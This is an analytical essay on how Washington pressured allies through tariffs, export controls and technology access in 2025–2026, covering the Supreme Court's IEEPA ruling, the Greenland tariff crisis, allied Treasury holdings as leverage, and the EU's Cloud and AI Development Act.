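Military protection does not seem to explain the tariff bargains by itself. Japan pledged about 14 percent of a year's output and South Korea 19 percent, compared with 3 percent for the EU. Protection could account for that gap, since Japan and South Korea have nuclear-armed neighbours and no nuclear-armed ally except the United States. But Switzerland has no American security guarantee, and its companies pledged $200 billion, about 21 percent of its output, before the United States cut the tariff on Swiss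 goods from 39 to 15 percent in November 2025.

The pledges aren't strictly comparable, because Japan's is largely government-backed finance, while Switzerland's is a total of companies' plans, some of which may already have existed. Still, the Swiss pledge is hard to explain by military protection. A rich country that sells a lot to Americans will evidently promise a huge sum just to keep selling to them. The EU may have promised less because its own market is much larger and it had more room to retaliate.

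### Digital taxes and the threat to withhold chips

Canada planned to tax large digital companies at 3 percent of their revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. Trump called the tax a "direct and blatant" attack and broke off trade talks on 27 June. Ottawa abandoned it two days later, hoping to placate him and get a better trade deal, according to Newswav's *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*, a repost of a Euronews article. Britain had considered cutting its own 2 percent tax but reached a trade deal without doing so, according to the same article.

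Canada gained little by dropping its digital tax. It still had no deal on 1 August, when Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25 to 35 percent. Britain had reached a deal while keeping its own digital tax. The two countries' dependence on the American market better explains why only Canada gave way. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so it could hardly leave the talks suspended. Washington did not publicly threaten to withhold technology from either country.

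On 25 August 2025, Trump warned in a post that he would impose "substantial additional Tariffs" on every country with digital taxes or regulations, and restrict exports of "our Highly Protected Technology and Chips", unless it removed them. The Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes* quotes the post. Four days earlier, the EU had promised to buy $40 billion of American chips.

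A European Commission spokeswoman answered Trump's complaint about digital taxes by saying that the EU and its members had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on their territory (Bloomberg Government, *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US*, 2025). On 5 September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. Washington drew up restrictions on chips and AI models over the following year, but none of them was a punishment for digital taxes or rules.

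The British case came closest to using technology as leverage. In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on cooperation in AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. In December it emerged that Washington had suspended work on it because American officials were frustrated with the wider trade talks, in which they wanted concessions on food standards, industrial goods and the digital tax. The pause put joint research and regulatory cooperation at risk, but British companies could still buy American chips and use American models. It harmed Britain far less than a cut-off would have, which probably explains why London didn't hurry to give way.

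### What the Supreme Court took away

Washington imposed its general tariffs on allies in 2025 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which is also the basis for most sanctions. On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ended this use of the law in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Six of the nine justices held that a power to "regulate" imports doesn't include a power to tax them. IEEPA lists many things a president may do in an emergency, such as blocking or prohibiting trade, but it doesn't mention tariffs.

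The ruling mainly limited how quickly Trump can raise tariffs. In April 2025 he raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent within a week of announcing it, and to 125 percent the day after. He could still move this fast when he threatened European allies with tariffs over Greenland in January 2026. The other laws he can use take longer or apply more narrowly.

| Law | What it allows | Main limit | Effect of the ruling |
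|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Blocking or banning trade and payments | A declared emergency | No more tariffs, but sanctions continue |
| Section 122 of the Trade Act | A temporary charge on imports of up to 15% | 150 days | None directly |
| Section 301 of the Trade Act | Tariffs on countries that trade unfairly | An investigation for each country | None directly |
| Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act | Tariffs on particular products for national security | An investigation for each product | None directly |
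| Export Control Reform Act | Requiring or refusing licences for exports | Covers technology and goods with security uses | None directly |

The limit on the president's power to impose tariffs doesn't cover export controls, because Congress expressly gave the executive branch the power to license exports, and refusing a licence isn't a tax. Even IEEPA still lets a president "prevent or prohibit" exports. A president who declares an emergency under that law can ban the sale of a chip to a German company but can't impose a tariff on a German car.

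Washington would find it harder to charge for technology than to withhold it, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. This may explain why the tariff Trump imposed in January 2026 is indirect. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 25 percent charge on certain AI chips that enter the United States but aren't meant for use there. Trump had promised the American government a quarter of the revenue from Nvidia's H200 sales to China, and the tariff collects it as the chips pass through the country. Allied companies also pay if their orders take this route. The tariff's technical limits fit the H200 and a similar AMD chip, so buyers of Nvidia's newer processors avoid it. The March 2026 draft rule, which would have tied the largest chip orders to investment in America, was another way to get money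 for access without a tax.

The court's reasoning could still leave unusual export controls open to legal challenge. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which judges want clear permission from Congress before they let the executive use an old law for something new and very large. Only two other justices joined that part, so it isn't binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). A company challenging an order like the one to Anthropic could argue that the government had wrongly extended export law to people who merely use software over the internet. Mayer Brown notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to cloud services, which suggests that many members doubted whether existing law covered them. An ordinary ban on shipping chips is much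 less vulnerable, because the law was written to license such exports.

### How Washington rebuilt its tariffs

After the ruling, Trump imposed a 10 percent tariff on imports from around the world under Section 122. That law is for serious balance-of-payments problems, and government lawyers had earlier told a court that it had no obvious application to trade deficits, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Court of International Trade ruled against the new tariff too, according to Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*. But an appeals court let the government keep collecting it during the case, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026). The tariff ran its full 150 days.

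When it expired on 24 July, Washington replaced it with tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 trading partners under Section 301. Washington justified them by saying the partners did too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. Wiseman and Anderson (2026), in *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries*, report that the 60 partners supply 99 percent of American imports, so the list must include nearly every significant ally. An official told the reporters that some countries had tightened their enforcement to get a lower rate. India's rate fell from 12.5 to 10 percent. Japan objected and Australia's trade minister called the tariffs "completely unjustified", according to AP's *US tariff hikes linked to claims of foreign forced labor* (2026), while Brazil said it would start the process for possible retaliation.

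The United States is preparing a broader replacement. In March 2026, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) began investigating whether China, the EU, South Korea and other economies produce more manufactured goods than they can sell at a fair price. On 25 November it found against 14 of them. The 14 also include Japan, Taiwan and Switzerland, but not Britain or Canada, according to Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026). USTR proposes a tariff of 15 percent on the EU and up to 20 percent on China, and the public can comment until 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026).

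ABC News' *Trump admin proposes new tariffs on China, EU* (2026) quotes Jamieson Greer, the Trade Representative, as saying that the proposed rate for each country "maintains the deals we made with them". The deals probably set the rates, and the investigations supplied a new legal basis for them, since an investigation of European overproduction is unlikely to have independently arrived at the 15 percent agreed in Scotland 16 months earlier. Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026) quotes an earlier statement by Greer's office that such investigations would deal with many of the issues behind the tariffs that the court struck down.

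For allies, the deals have therefore largely survived.

- **European Union.** Its member states gave final approval to their side of the Turnberry deal on 25 June 2026, shortly before a deadline that Trump had set for 4 July, according to The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026). In November the Commission rejected the charge of overproduction and told Washington to respect the 15 percent ceiling. HuffPost Greece's *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (2026) adds that the European Parliament had secured safeguards in case the United States broke its commitments.
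- **Japan and South Korea.** Both are among the 14 economies, presumably at the 15 percent in their deals. Trump had threatened in January 2026 to return Korea to 25 percent because its parliament hadn't yet approved the agreement.
- **Canada.** It still has no comparable deal, but goods that qualify for duty-free treatment under the North American trade agreement are exempt from the July tariffs.
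- **Britain.** It escaped the November proposal, though not the forced-labour tariffs, since it supplies about 2 percent of American imports and a list that covers 99 percent can't leave it out.

### What the allies were paying for

The court ruling removed the legal basis for the tariffs that had led allies to negotiate, and the American importers who had paid those tariffs got refunds. This was almost an experiment, because the allies could then have withdrawn their promises. The EU had delayed its side of the deal, but it went ahead four months after the ruling.

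Supporters of the security-first view can reasonably say that this is how a protected country behaves, but the EU also had a good commercial reason. The joint statement limits the Section 232 tariffs on cars, medicines, semiconductors and timber, and the ruling did not affect that law. If the EU had abandoned the deal, the tariff on German cars could have returned to 27.5 percent. Brussels also knew by June that Washington was preparing new tariffs under other laws. Market access explains most of the concessions, including those of Switzerland, which has no US military protection. Protection seems to have mattered more for how allies responded, because it made a long fight with Washington riskier for Europe, Japan and South Korea.

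Technology appeared in nearly all of these bargains, usually as something Washington wanted to sell or protect. It wanted Europeans to buy chips and governments not to tax or regulate American platforms. It used access to technology as a threat only in August and December 2025, and neither attempt produced a known concession at the time.

Europe sold $771 billion of goods to the United States in 2024 and bought $504 billion, according to figures in Besch and Varma's study. In services, which include much of what American technology companies sell, Europe bought $433 billion in 2023 and sold $317 billion. Each side therefore finds it easiest to threaten the other where it is the bigger customer, which is partly why Washington puts tariffs on goods and allied governments tax or regulate digital services.

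Washington won most of its concessions in 2025 by threatening tariffs, even though Liu and Yang find that refusing to buy has only about half the effect of refusing to sell. The tariff threat was probably more believable, because a tariff brings money into the Treasury while a ban on chip exports reduces Nvidia's revenue. But tariffs also raise prices for Americans, and voters may have minded. Tariffs were a major issue in the November 2026 elections, in which the Republicans lost both chambers of Congress.

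Dependence on technology may still have influenced the talks without anyone mentioning it. In 2025 the EU prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods but didn't target cloud services or software. Fear of losing those services could be one reason, although tariffs on goods are also easier to design, and the EU suspended even those. In Hirschman's account, a small country gives way without being threatened, so this kind of influence can't be found by studying public demands.

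The balance between tariffs and export controls as threats has also changed since 2025. A new Section 301 tariff takes months of investigation and public comment, while the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models with one letter. A president who wants to pressure an ally within days now has fewer tariffs to choose from but the same export controls as before. Threatening to withhold chips and models may therefore be more tempting than it was when Trump could set any tariff overnight.

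## Whether allies can use their money: the Greenland crisis of January 2026

In January 2026 Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on eight European countries until Denmark sold Greenland to the United States. The countries refused, and he dropped the threat four days later. Many commentators thought financial pressure had made him back down. Europeans own trillions of dollars' worth of American bonds and shares, prices fell that week, and a Danish pension fund said it was selling. If the commentators are right, allies can use their investments to counter Washington's control of chips and software.

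The argument that creditors have leverage over the United States rests on its need to borrow. Its deficit is about $1.8 trillion a year, and foreigners own about a third of marketable US government bonds, known as Treasuries, according to *The Debt Leverage Debate* (2026), a paper from the Spanish research foundation Funcas. American politicians have long worried about this dependence. Setser (2024), in *Power and Financial Interdependence*, recalls Hillary Clinton asking how the United States could enforce trade law "against its banker", meaning China. In 2004, former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers described a "balance of financial terror", in which only the fear of losses kept lenders from selling. The current Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has called himself "the nation's most important bond salesman".

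### What Europeans own, and who decides

Estimates of European holdings of US assets range from $3.6 trillion to $15 trillion, mostly because they count different things. *The U.S. has 'escalation dominance' in a debt war* (Ma, 2026) reports the lowest figure, which comes from the research firm Capital Economics and covers only Treasuries. CBS News' *Danish pension fund to sell $100 million in U.S. Treasuries* cites a Deutsche Bank figure of $8 trillion, which also includes shares and other bonds. Besch and Varma cite $15 trillion for all US financial assets. A column by the economists Paola Subacchi and Paul van den Noord, reprinted in World Commerce Review (2026), gives $12.6 trillion. The estimates probably also differ on whether "Europe" means the EU or includes Britain, Switzerland and Norway.

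CBS News adds that the $8 trillion is nearly double what the rest of the world owns. That can't be right, because Funcas puts all foreign holdings of American securities above $35 trillion. The $3.6 trillion in Treasuries matters most for a threat against the federal budget, because no other securities finance the government directly.

Most of the owners are pension funds, insurers and other private investors. A European government can't simply tell them to sell, because the law usually obliges them to invest in their clients' interest. Some hold Treasuries as collateral for other trades or as a substitute for cash, and would need a replacement if they sold. *International trade suppression and the demand for US Treasuries* (Subacchi and Van den Noord, 2025) found that private investors accounted for most of the recent growth in European demand, while official holdings had stalled.

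There are exceptions. Norway, one of the eight countries Trump threatened, has a state-owned fund worth about $2 trillion, with roughly half of it in American assets. Japan is the largest foreign holder of Treasuries, with $1.19 trillion in December 2025, and its government controls much of that as currency reserves. This section is about treaty allies under pressure, so Japan is relevant, though Funcas sets it aside because it is a treaty ally. In May 2025, during the tariff talks, Japan's finance minister, Katsunobu Kato, said his country could use the holdings as leverage. Two days later he said Japan wasn't considering it.

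### What a large sale would do

A Treasury bond pays a fixed amount of interest. If many owners sell at once, the price falls, and a new buyer gets the same interest for less money. That raises the buyer's return, or yield, and Washington has to offer about the same yield on the next bonds it issues. Lenders also base the rates on mortgages and company loans on Treasury yields, so other American borrowers pay more.

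The size of the effect is uncertain. Federal Reserve economists Beltran, Kretchmer, Marquez and Thomas published one of the standard estimates in 2013. They found that if foreign governments and central banks bought $100 billion less of Treasuries in a month, the five-year yield would rise by 40 to 60 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The rise would shrink to about 20 basis points once the higher yield led private foreign investors to buy more.

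Suppose European investors sold a tenth of their Treasuries, $360 billion, within a month. The Treasury market has grown from about $8 trillion at the end of the period the Fed economists studied to about $30 trillion now, so a $360 billion sale today is proportionally about as large as a $100 billion sale was then. Yields would therefore jump by perhaps 0.5 percentage points, then settle about 0.2 points above their level before the sale.

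Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues estimate that each 20-basis-point rise in interest rates would cost Washington more than $60 billion a year. That is 0.2 percent of all $30 trillion of its debt, but bonds already in circulation keep paying their old rate. If Washington refinanced a third of its debt in the first year and borrowed another $1.8 trillion, the extra cost that year would be about $24 billion. It would approach $60 billion only as older bonds came due.

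The sellers would also lose money. A rise of half a percentage point in yields lowers the price of a five-year bond by a little over 2 percent, so if the Europeans' remaining $3.2 trillion were all in such bonds, they would lose about $70 billion. Owners who held the bonds until repayment would recover that loss, but they might not recover their currency losses. Every 5 percent fall in the dollar would take $400 billion off an $8 trillion portfolio for owners who count in euros and haven't insured against it. On these rough numbers, a mass sale would cost the allies more in the first year than it would cost the American government, which makes it a poor source of leverage.

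The damage would also spread to Europeans who own no American bonds. *Less special, less contagious?*, an analysis by the ESM, the euro area's rescue fund, finds that yields on German government bonds tend to rise when Treasury yields do. It finds that this link weakens when investors see less special value in Treasuries, but that the German bond market is too small to absorb much of the money that would leave them. Michael Brown, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, told clients that the euro would also soar, hurting exporters.

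The Federal Reserve could limit the harm to Washington by creating money and buying the bonds itself. In the panic of March 2020 it bought $1.1 trillion of them, three times the sale in the example. High inflation makes this harder, as Social Europe's *America's fiscal crisis is Europe's chance to build a treasury market* points out, because the new money can push prices up further. But a short intervention may be enough. In the autumn of 2022, with inflation near 10 percent, the Bank of England bought £19 billion of British government bonds in under three weeks and sold them within months.

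Washington could retaliate. Jonas Goltermann of Capital Economics notes that American investors own many European government bonds, and that European banks need dollar funding that ultimately depends on the Federal Reserve. He concludes that the United States firmly holds "escalation dominance", the ability to win each further round of a fight. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues think the banks' need for dollars weakens Washington's position instead, because banks that couldn't borrow dollars from the Fed would have to raise them by selling Treasuries, which would push yields up even more. Both sides are probably partly right, since such a fight would be ruinous for European banks and very expensive for Washington.

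The holdings can also become a weakness. Setser explains that sanctions let the United States use a creditor's bonds against it, and that China now worries about this. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. Freezing a Danish pension fund's account would be an extraordinary step for the United States to take against an ally, but a European government planning a hostile sale would have to consider that risk.

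A real panic could be much worse than the example, because the estimate describes fairly orderly markets. Hedge funds now own a large share of Treasuries, bought mostly with borrowed money, and they have to sell quickly when prices move against them. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, the yield on 30-year Treasuries briefly passed 5 percent without any foreign government having to order a sale. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues cite reports that the rise prompted him to suspend many of the tariffs for 90 days.

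### From the tariff threat to Davos

Denmark and seven European allies sent a few soldiers to Greenland in January 2026. The official purpose was an exercise, but the countries also wanted to show support for Danish sovereignty (Cook, 2026, *EU seeks to reassure a Trump-rattled Greenland*). By then, Trump had refused for a year to rule out taking the island by force.

On Saturday 17 January he announced a tariff on all eight countries, including Germany, France and Britain. It would start at 10 percent in February, rise to 25 percent in June, and last until there was a deal for the "Complete and Total purchase of Greenland".

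On Sunday Emmanuel Macron called for the EU to use its anti-coercion instrument. Officials also discussed the tariffs on €93 billion of American goods that the EU had suspended in 2025. The suspension was due to run out in early February.

European shares fell on Monday, when American markets were closed for a holiday. On Tuesday the S&P 500, the main index of American shares, fell about 2 percent, and Treasuries fell too. The same day AkademikerPension, a Danish fund that manages about $25 billion for academics, said it would sell all its Treasuries, worth about $100 million, by the end of the month.

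On Wednesday the European Parliament froze its work on the Turnberry trade deal. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Bessent told reporters that Denmark's investment in Treasuries, "like Denmark itself, is irrelevant". Trump then said in his speech there that he wouldn't use force. Later that day he cancelled the tariffs because he and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, had agreed on a "framework of a future deal" on Arctic security, according to PBS News' *Trump cancels tariff threat over Greenland* (2026). American shares recovered part of their loss.

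Bessent was rude about the Danish sale, but he was right that it was small. AkademikerPension owned less than a thirty-thousandth of Europe's Treasuries. Its investment chief, Anders Schelde, blamed weak American public finances and said the decision was not directly related to the dispute, although he added that the dispute hadn't made it any harder. He also said the fund would probably never be able to leave the American market completely, because American shares had contributed so much to its returns. CIO's *Danish Pension to Sell Off All US Bonds Over ‘Weak’ US Finances* reports a much larger sale, of $7.7 billion to $8.8 billion, by the Swedish pension fund Alecta. But Alecta had been selling since the beginning of 2025, a year before the crisis, so its sale can't have been a response to the threat to Greenland.

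### Why Trump backed down

Besch and Varma attribute the retreat to the EU's threat to use the anti-coercion instrument, the fall in the markets, and weak support at home for Trump's plans, but they don't say how much each contributed. At one point they also say the European threat caused the market fall, which would make the threat the main cause.

The timing of the sell-off doesn't show whether investors were reacting to Trump's announcement or to Macron's reply. Both came at the weekend, so investors learned of them together, and a 25 percent tariff on some of America's largest trading partners was reason enough to sell. A Bloomberg report from that day, linked in *Danish Pension Fund AkademikerPension to Exit US Treasuries* (2026), attributed the fall in Treasuries to a rout in Japanese government bonds as well as to the Danish sale.

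In January 2026 Trump faced both falling markets and a European threat, but earlier disputes suggest that the markets mattered more. In April 2025 markets fell steeply and he suspended his tariffs within a week, although the EU had done little more than approve a modest list of counter-tariffs. In July 2025 the EU approved its €93 billion list while American shares stood near record highs. Trump kept up the pressure, and the EU accepted a 15 percent tariff. Three cases can't prove much, particularly as few people in July 2025 expected the EU to carry out its threat.

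That explanation is hard to accept because the fall in January was so mild. In April 2025 American shares had lost about 10 percent in two days, five times as much, and Trump had held out for several days. He was unlikely to drop a plan he cared about over a much smaller fall on a single Tuesday. Either he had learned to act sooner or something else made this retreat easy.

Opposition at home may have made Trump back down. A YouGov poll found that 8 percent of Americans supported invading Greenland and 73 percent opposed it. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, called the threats "completely inappropriate", and members of both parties travelled to Copenhagen to support Denmark. But most of this opposition was already known before 17 January, and it hadn't stopped him from making the threat. It can explain why he had little to lose by backing down, but not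 why he did so that Wednesday.

The anti-coercion instrument was too slow to matter by itself, since its normal procedure takes about six months and the American tariff was two weeks away. The €93 billion list was a more immediate danger because it could take effect within days of Trump's tariff. It may have mattered most for its effect on investors, who would have had no trade war to fear if Europe had given in at once, as many expected after Turnberry. European resistance probably deepened the market's fall, which is the most convincing part of Besch and Varma's account.

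Rutte's framework gave Trump a way out of the dispute. A 1951 treaty already let American forces operate in Greenland, so Denmark could offer more cooperation without giving up territory. In September 2026 the three governments signed an agreement that builds on the treaty and gives Washington a larger military presence and a means of blocking some foreign investment (Euronews, *No, Greenland isn't being handed over to Trump*, 2026). Trump did not get the island, but he gained these concessions from Denmark after the tariff threat had ended.

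None of these explanations depends on allied governments using their financial holdings. Investors in New York, London and Copenhagen sold because they expected a trade war to cost them money. The fall in markets helped Denmark, but no Danish official could have ordered it or offered to stop it. It limited what Washington could do without causing financial losses, and it benefited the allies mainly because they had refused to give in.

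### Buying less instead of selling

In "Leverage lies in marginal demand", Subacchi and van den Noord argue that the debate should focus on how much new US debt Europeans buy, rather than on whether they sell the bonds they already own. According to a summary by the Amsterdam School of Economics (2026), where van den Noord works, Europeans can't use their existing bonds as leverage without hurting themselves. But Washington always needs buyers for new debt, and Europeans can gradually buy less of it. They would avoid most of the losses because they wouldn't have to sell into a falling market.

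European holdings of Treasuries have nearly doubled since 2019, to $3.6 trillion. They have grown by perhaps $250 billion to $300 billion a year, which equals about 15 percent of the present deficit. If Europeans stopped adding to their holdings and only replaced bonds as they came due, Washington would have to find other buyers for that amount every year. Based on the Fed economists' long-run estimate, scaled to today's market, one year of this would raise yields by roughly 15 basis points.

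China is the precedent for this. It cut its holdings of Treasuries from $1.32 trillion in 2013 to $683 billion in December 2025, an average of about $50 billion a year, without a crash. *Should Europe continue to fund U.S. federal debt?* (Subacchi and van den Noord, 2025) uses an economic model of the United States, the euro area and China to examine whether Europe should do the same.

China's example also shows the weakness of the strategy, because a withdrawal slow enough to limit the seller's losses gives other buyers time to step in. American households, investment funds, the Federal Reserve and Europeans took up much of what China no longer wanted. Washington changed none of its China policies to win China back as a buyer, and it imposed tariffs and export controls on the country in the same years. Europe's withdrawal would matter more, because Europe has been making up for China's,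 and it is less obvious who would replace Europe.

There may also be too few good alternatives to American assets. DIW, a German economic research institute, expects investors to become gradually less concentrated in American assets. But it points out that money still flows back into the dollar in acute crises, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It considers an abrupt "Sell America" move unrealistic and of little use to Europe in the short or medium term.

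The larger problem is that governments can't use a gradual change by thousands of private investors as a threat, because they can't promise that the buying will resume if Washington makes a concession. The Amsterdam summary itself says that the change would come from individual investors rather than political decisions, and that Europe has no financial "weapon". Such a change could weaken the United States over a decade, but it wouldn't give any ally something to bargain with in a week like the one in January.

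Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues propose ways for governments to influence new purchases without ordering anyone to sell.

- **Bank rules.** Large euro-area banks must hold capital equal to at least 3 percent of their total assets, whatever those assets are. If regulators exempted European government bonds but not American ones, Treasuries would become more expensive for banks to hold by comparison.
- **Limits on borrowed money.** Hedge funds buy Treasuries with short-term loans and put in a small part of the price themselves. A fund with $1 million that has to put in 1 percent can hold $100 million of bonds. If regulators raised that to 2 percent, it could hold only $50 million.
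- **A tax on buying American assets.** The United States taxed its own citizens' purchases of foreign securities from 1964 to 1974, which added about one percentage point to the cost of foreign borrowing. Less money left the country, but much of the business moved to London.

These proposals only partly answer the objection that governments have no control. Most of the hedge funds and trading are in London, so Britain would have to take part and would lose business by doing so. Regulators would justify the first two as ways of making banks and markets safer, so offering to drop either in return for lower tariffs would be awkward. The tax is easier to bargain with because a government can openly raise or lower it, but it is also the measure most likely to bring American retaliation. Brown's alternative, a "buyer's strike" at auctions of new Treasuries, would be quicker than any of these, but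 he thinks it would be difficult to organise.

### Holdings compared with technology

The table compares what allies can do with their American assets to what Washington can do with chips, cloud services and AI models.

| | Allies' holdings of American assets | American control of technology |
|---|---|---|
| Who can give the order | Hardly anyone, outside Japan, Norway and a few central banks | The Commerce Department or the Treasury |
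| How fast it works | Within hours in a panic, over years if investors only buy less | Within hours for a hosted AI model, over months or years for chips |
| Who else is hurt | The sellers, European borrowers and exporters | American technology companies, and users it wasn't aimed at |
| Whether it can be repeated | Buying less can, but a bond can be sold only once | Yes, as long as the customers stay |

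The first row matters most. The Commerce Department needed only one letter to make Anthropic shut off two models the same evening. No European official could have made AkademikerPension sell its $100 million, let alone all of Europe's funds sell $360 billion. Japan's government could order such a sale, but that would drive up the yen and hurt the carmakers it had just protected in its trade deal.

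Financial pressure and technology cut-offs are closer in speed than the usual picture of patient creditors suggests. Bond and share prices react as soon as investors think a sale is likely. That reaction may have helped change Trump's position in four days, faster than any known technology cut-off has changed an ally's. But investors decide when prices move. In July 2025 they stayed calm while the EU negotiated, so it had to bargain without market pressure.

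Each side would also hurt itself by acting. A technology cut-off would reduce the revenue of a few American companies, which could lobby to end it. A mass sale of Treasuries would reduce the pensions of millions of Europeans, and their governments would have to defend that at the next election. Japan, Norway and the EU would each be better off if one of the others did the selling, so a joint threat would be hard to sustain.

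Trump retreated in January, but at the NATO summit in Ankara in July 2026 he again said the United States should control Greenland. Euronews' *Trump's new Greenland threat triggers Europe's unhealed trauma* (2026) described the fight over the island as far from over. By then the Supreme Court had taken away his power to impose tariffs overnight, so investors had much less reason to sell when he renewed the claim. The episode didn't show whether another market fall would have stopped him.

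## Whether using the power drives allies away

Washington can keep threatening to withhold technology only while its allies remain customers, and every threat gives them a reason to leave. A president has good reason to save the threat for something important if allies could leave within a few years, but much less reason if leaving would take decades, because a presidential term lasts only four years.

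### Why fear can be enough

In the model by Clayton and colleagues, allies start to leave before anyone has threatened them. The basic version is about finance, but the economists expect the same logic to apply in other sectors where a service improves as more people use it.

A government in the model knows that the hegemon will later demand everything its firms gain from the hegemon's service. In the earlier example, the firm earns 100 with American software but keeps only the 70 it would earn without it. A domestic rival also gets worse as it loses users to the American software. If the firm could then earn only 60 with the rival, Washington could demand 40 instead of 30. The government therefore does best to ban the American software and subsidise the rival from the start.

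When every government replaces the hegemon's service with its own, each country runs a small system and all of them lose the benefits of scale. Each departure also makes the hegemon's service less useful to the remaining customers, which gives their governments another reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". The hegemon loses too, because other countries no longer depend on it.

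The economists describe complete separation as an extreme result and expect only a tendency towards it in practice. Real allies have kept much of what they gain from American technology, so they have less reason to leave than the countries in the model. They also can't always build a substitute with subsidies. Doing so is realistic for a system that carries messages between banks, but much less so for advanced processors.

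The same model shows how a hegemon could keep its customers. Suppose it binds itself in advance to take only a fixed share, μ, of what a firm earns with its service:

T = μV

If μ is 10 percent, the firm in the example pays 10 and keeps 90, more than the 70 it would earn alone. Its government now has a reason to allow the American software. Washington gets 10 instead of a theoretical 30, but it would get nothing if the firm stopped using the software. Washington's share has to be small, because governments would go back to banning the software if it took too much. Both sides do better than they would after a complete separation, though the allies would do better still if there were no hegemon.

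Clayton and colleagues suggest that organisations such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization can preserve American power by limiting how Washington uses it. They think powerful governments may have become less committed to these organisations' rules, which would help explain the recent rise in threats. Their result depends on the assumption that the hegemon can make a promise it can't later break, which is the hardest condition to meet in practice.

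Washington could also lose a lot of leverage while keeping most of its customers, because a hegemon's power falls steeply when even a small alternative appears, as in satellite navigation.

### Europe built Galileo anyway

Europe went ahead with Galileo, the EU's own satellite navigation system, even though Washington had stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000. European transport ministers approved the main funding in March 2002. American officials had lobbied against Galileo, partly because they feared its signals would interfere with military use of GPS. French President Jacques Chirac had warned that without Galileo, Europe risked becoming a vassal of the United States.

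Chavez cites GPS as a precedent for American self-restraint, but restraint doesn't always seem to keep allies from building an alternative, as Europe did with Galileo. Washington could still deny Europe the GPS signal in a crisis, and it didn't promise to build satellites without the ability to degrade the signal until 2007, five years after Europe had committed to Galileo. Europe also wanted a stronger space industry, so it might have built Galileo even if it had trusted Washington completely.

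Private investors were supposed to pay for much of Galileo, but that plan collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers paid instead. The first public services began in December 2016, more than 14 years after the ministers' decision. Even then, Europe wasn't fully independent. In 2024 it launched four Galileo satellites on SpaceX rockets because its own new rocket was late and Russian ones were no longer available.

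Europeans kept using GPS. The two sides agreed in 2004 to make GPS and Galileo signals compatible, and most new phones now use both. A European who lost GPS tomorrow would probably notice little difference on a phone. In the model's terms, Galileo raised V° almost to V without making anyone give up GPS.

This is about the best outcome allies could hope for, but it is hard to repeat. A navigation signal is free, changes slowly and doesn't require moving data, so a phone can use two systems as easily as one, but a ministry that uses two cloud services has to pay for both and make its software run on each.

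### The EU's sovereignty package

The European Commission presented its technological sovereignty package on 3 June 2026, nine days before Washington barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, so the package wasn't a response to that order. It includes a strategy for open-source software and, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, two draft laws: the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) and a second Chips Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said one aim was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

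The EU Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) would assign each cloud service that public bodies buy to one of four levels of protection from foreign control. The table draws on Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington.

| Level | Main requirements | Could an American company qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Yes, if it runs the service from European data centres |
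| 2 | Staff and equipment in the EU and a security certificate. Foreign-owned companies must also protect customers from foreign data demands, cut-offs and sanctions | Doubtful, because American law can override such protections |
| 3 | European ownership and control | Only if the Commission recognises the United States as a trusted country |
| 4 | European ownership, a stricter certificate and control over all the software | No |

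Nearly every company that sells cloud services to the public sector would have to meet level 1. Providers can declare their own compliance with level 1, while the higher levels require a yearly outside audit. Level 1 excludes foreign-owned companies that have to report unexploited security flaws to a foreign government. China imposes such a duty, so this rule is a bigger obstacle for Chinese companies than for American ones.

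National governments would decide which services need more than level 1. They would assess the risks in sectors such as energy, health care, transport, law enforcement and defence. Private companies in critical sectors could make similar assessments, but they wouldn't have to unless the Commission later required it.

The conditions for level 3 matter most for Washington. Under the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a trusted country must not have measures that compel a provider to disrupt its service. It must not make providers enforce sanctions unless those sanctions are legitimate under EU or national law. It also must not impede the supply of the latest technology, and it must keep its cloud market and public contracts open to Europeans. American sanctions law and export controls clearly conflict with some of these conditions. The United States meets one of them,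 because the EU has formally accepted its protection of personal data. A legal challenge to that decision is still under appeal.

### How far the act would reach

Critics disagree about whether the draft is too strict or too weak. FleishmanHillard's *Beyond the headlines* (2026) reports that an association of large American technology companies called it "progressive market shutdown". It also cites an article in the news outlet Euractiv that described the drafters as anxious not to alienate the Americans. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, think the draft is more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence on foreign providers as a problem of information security.

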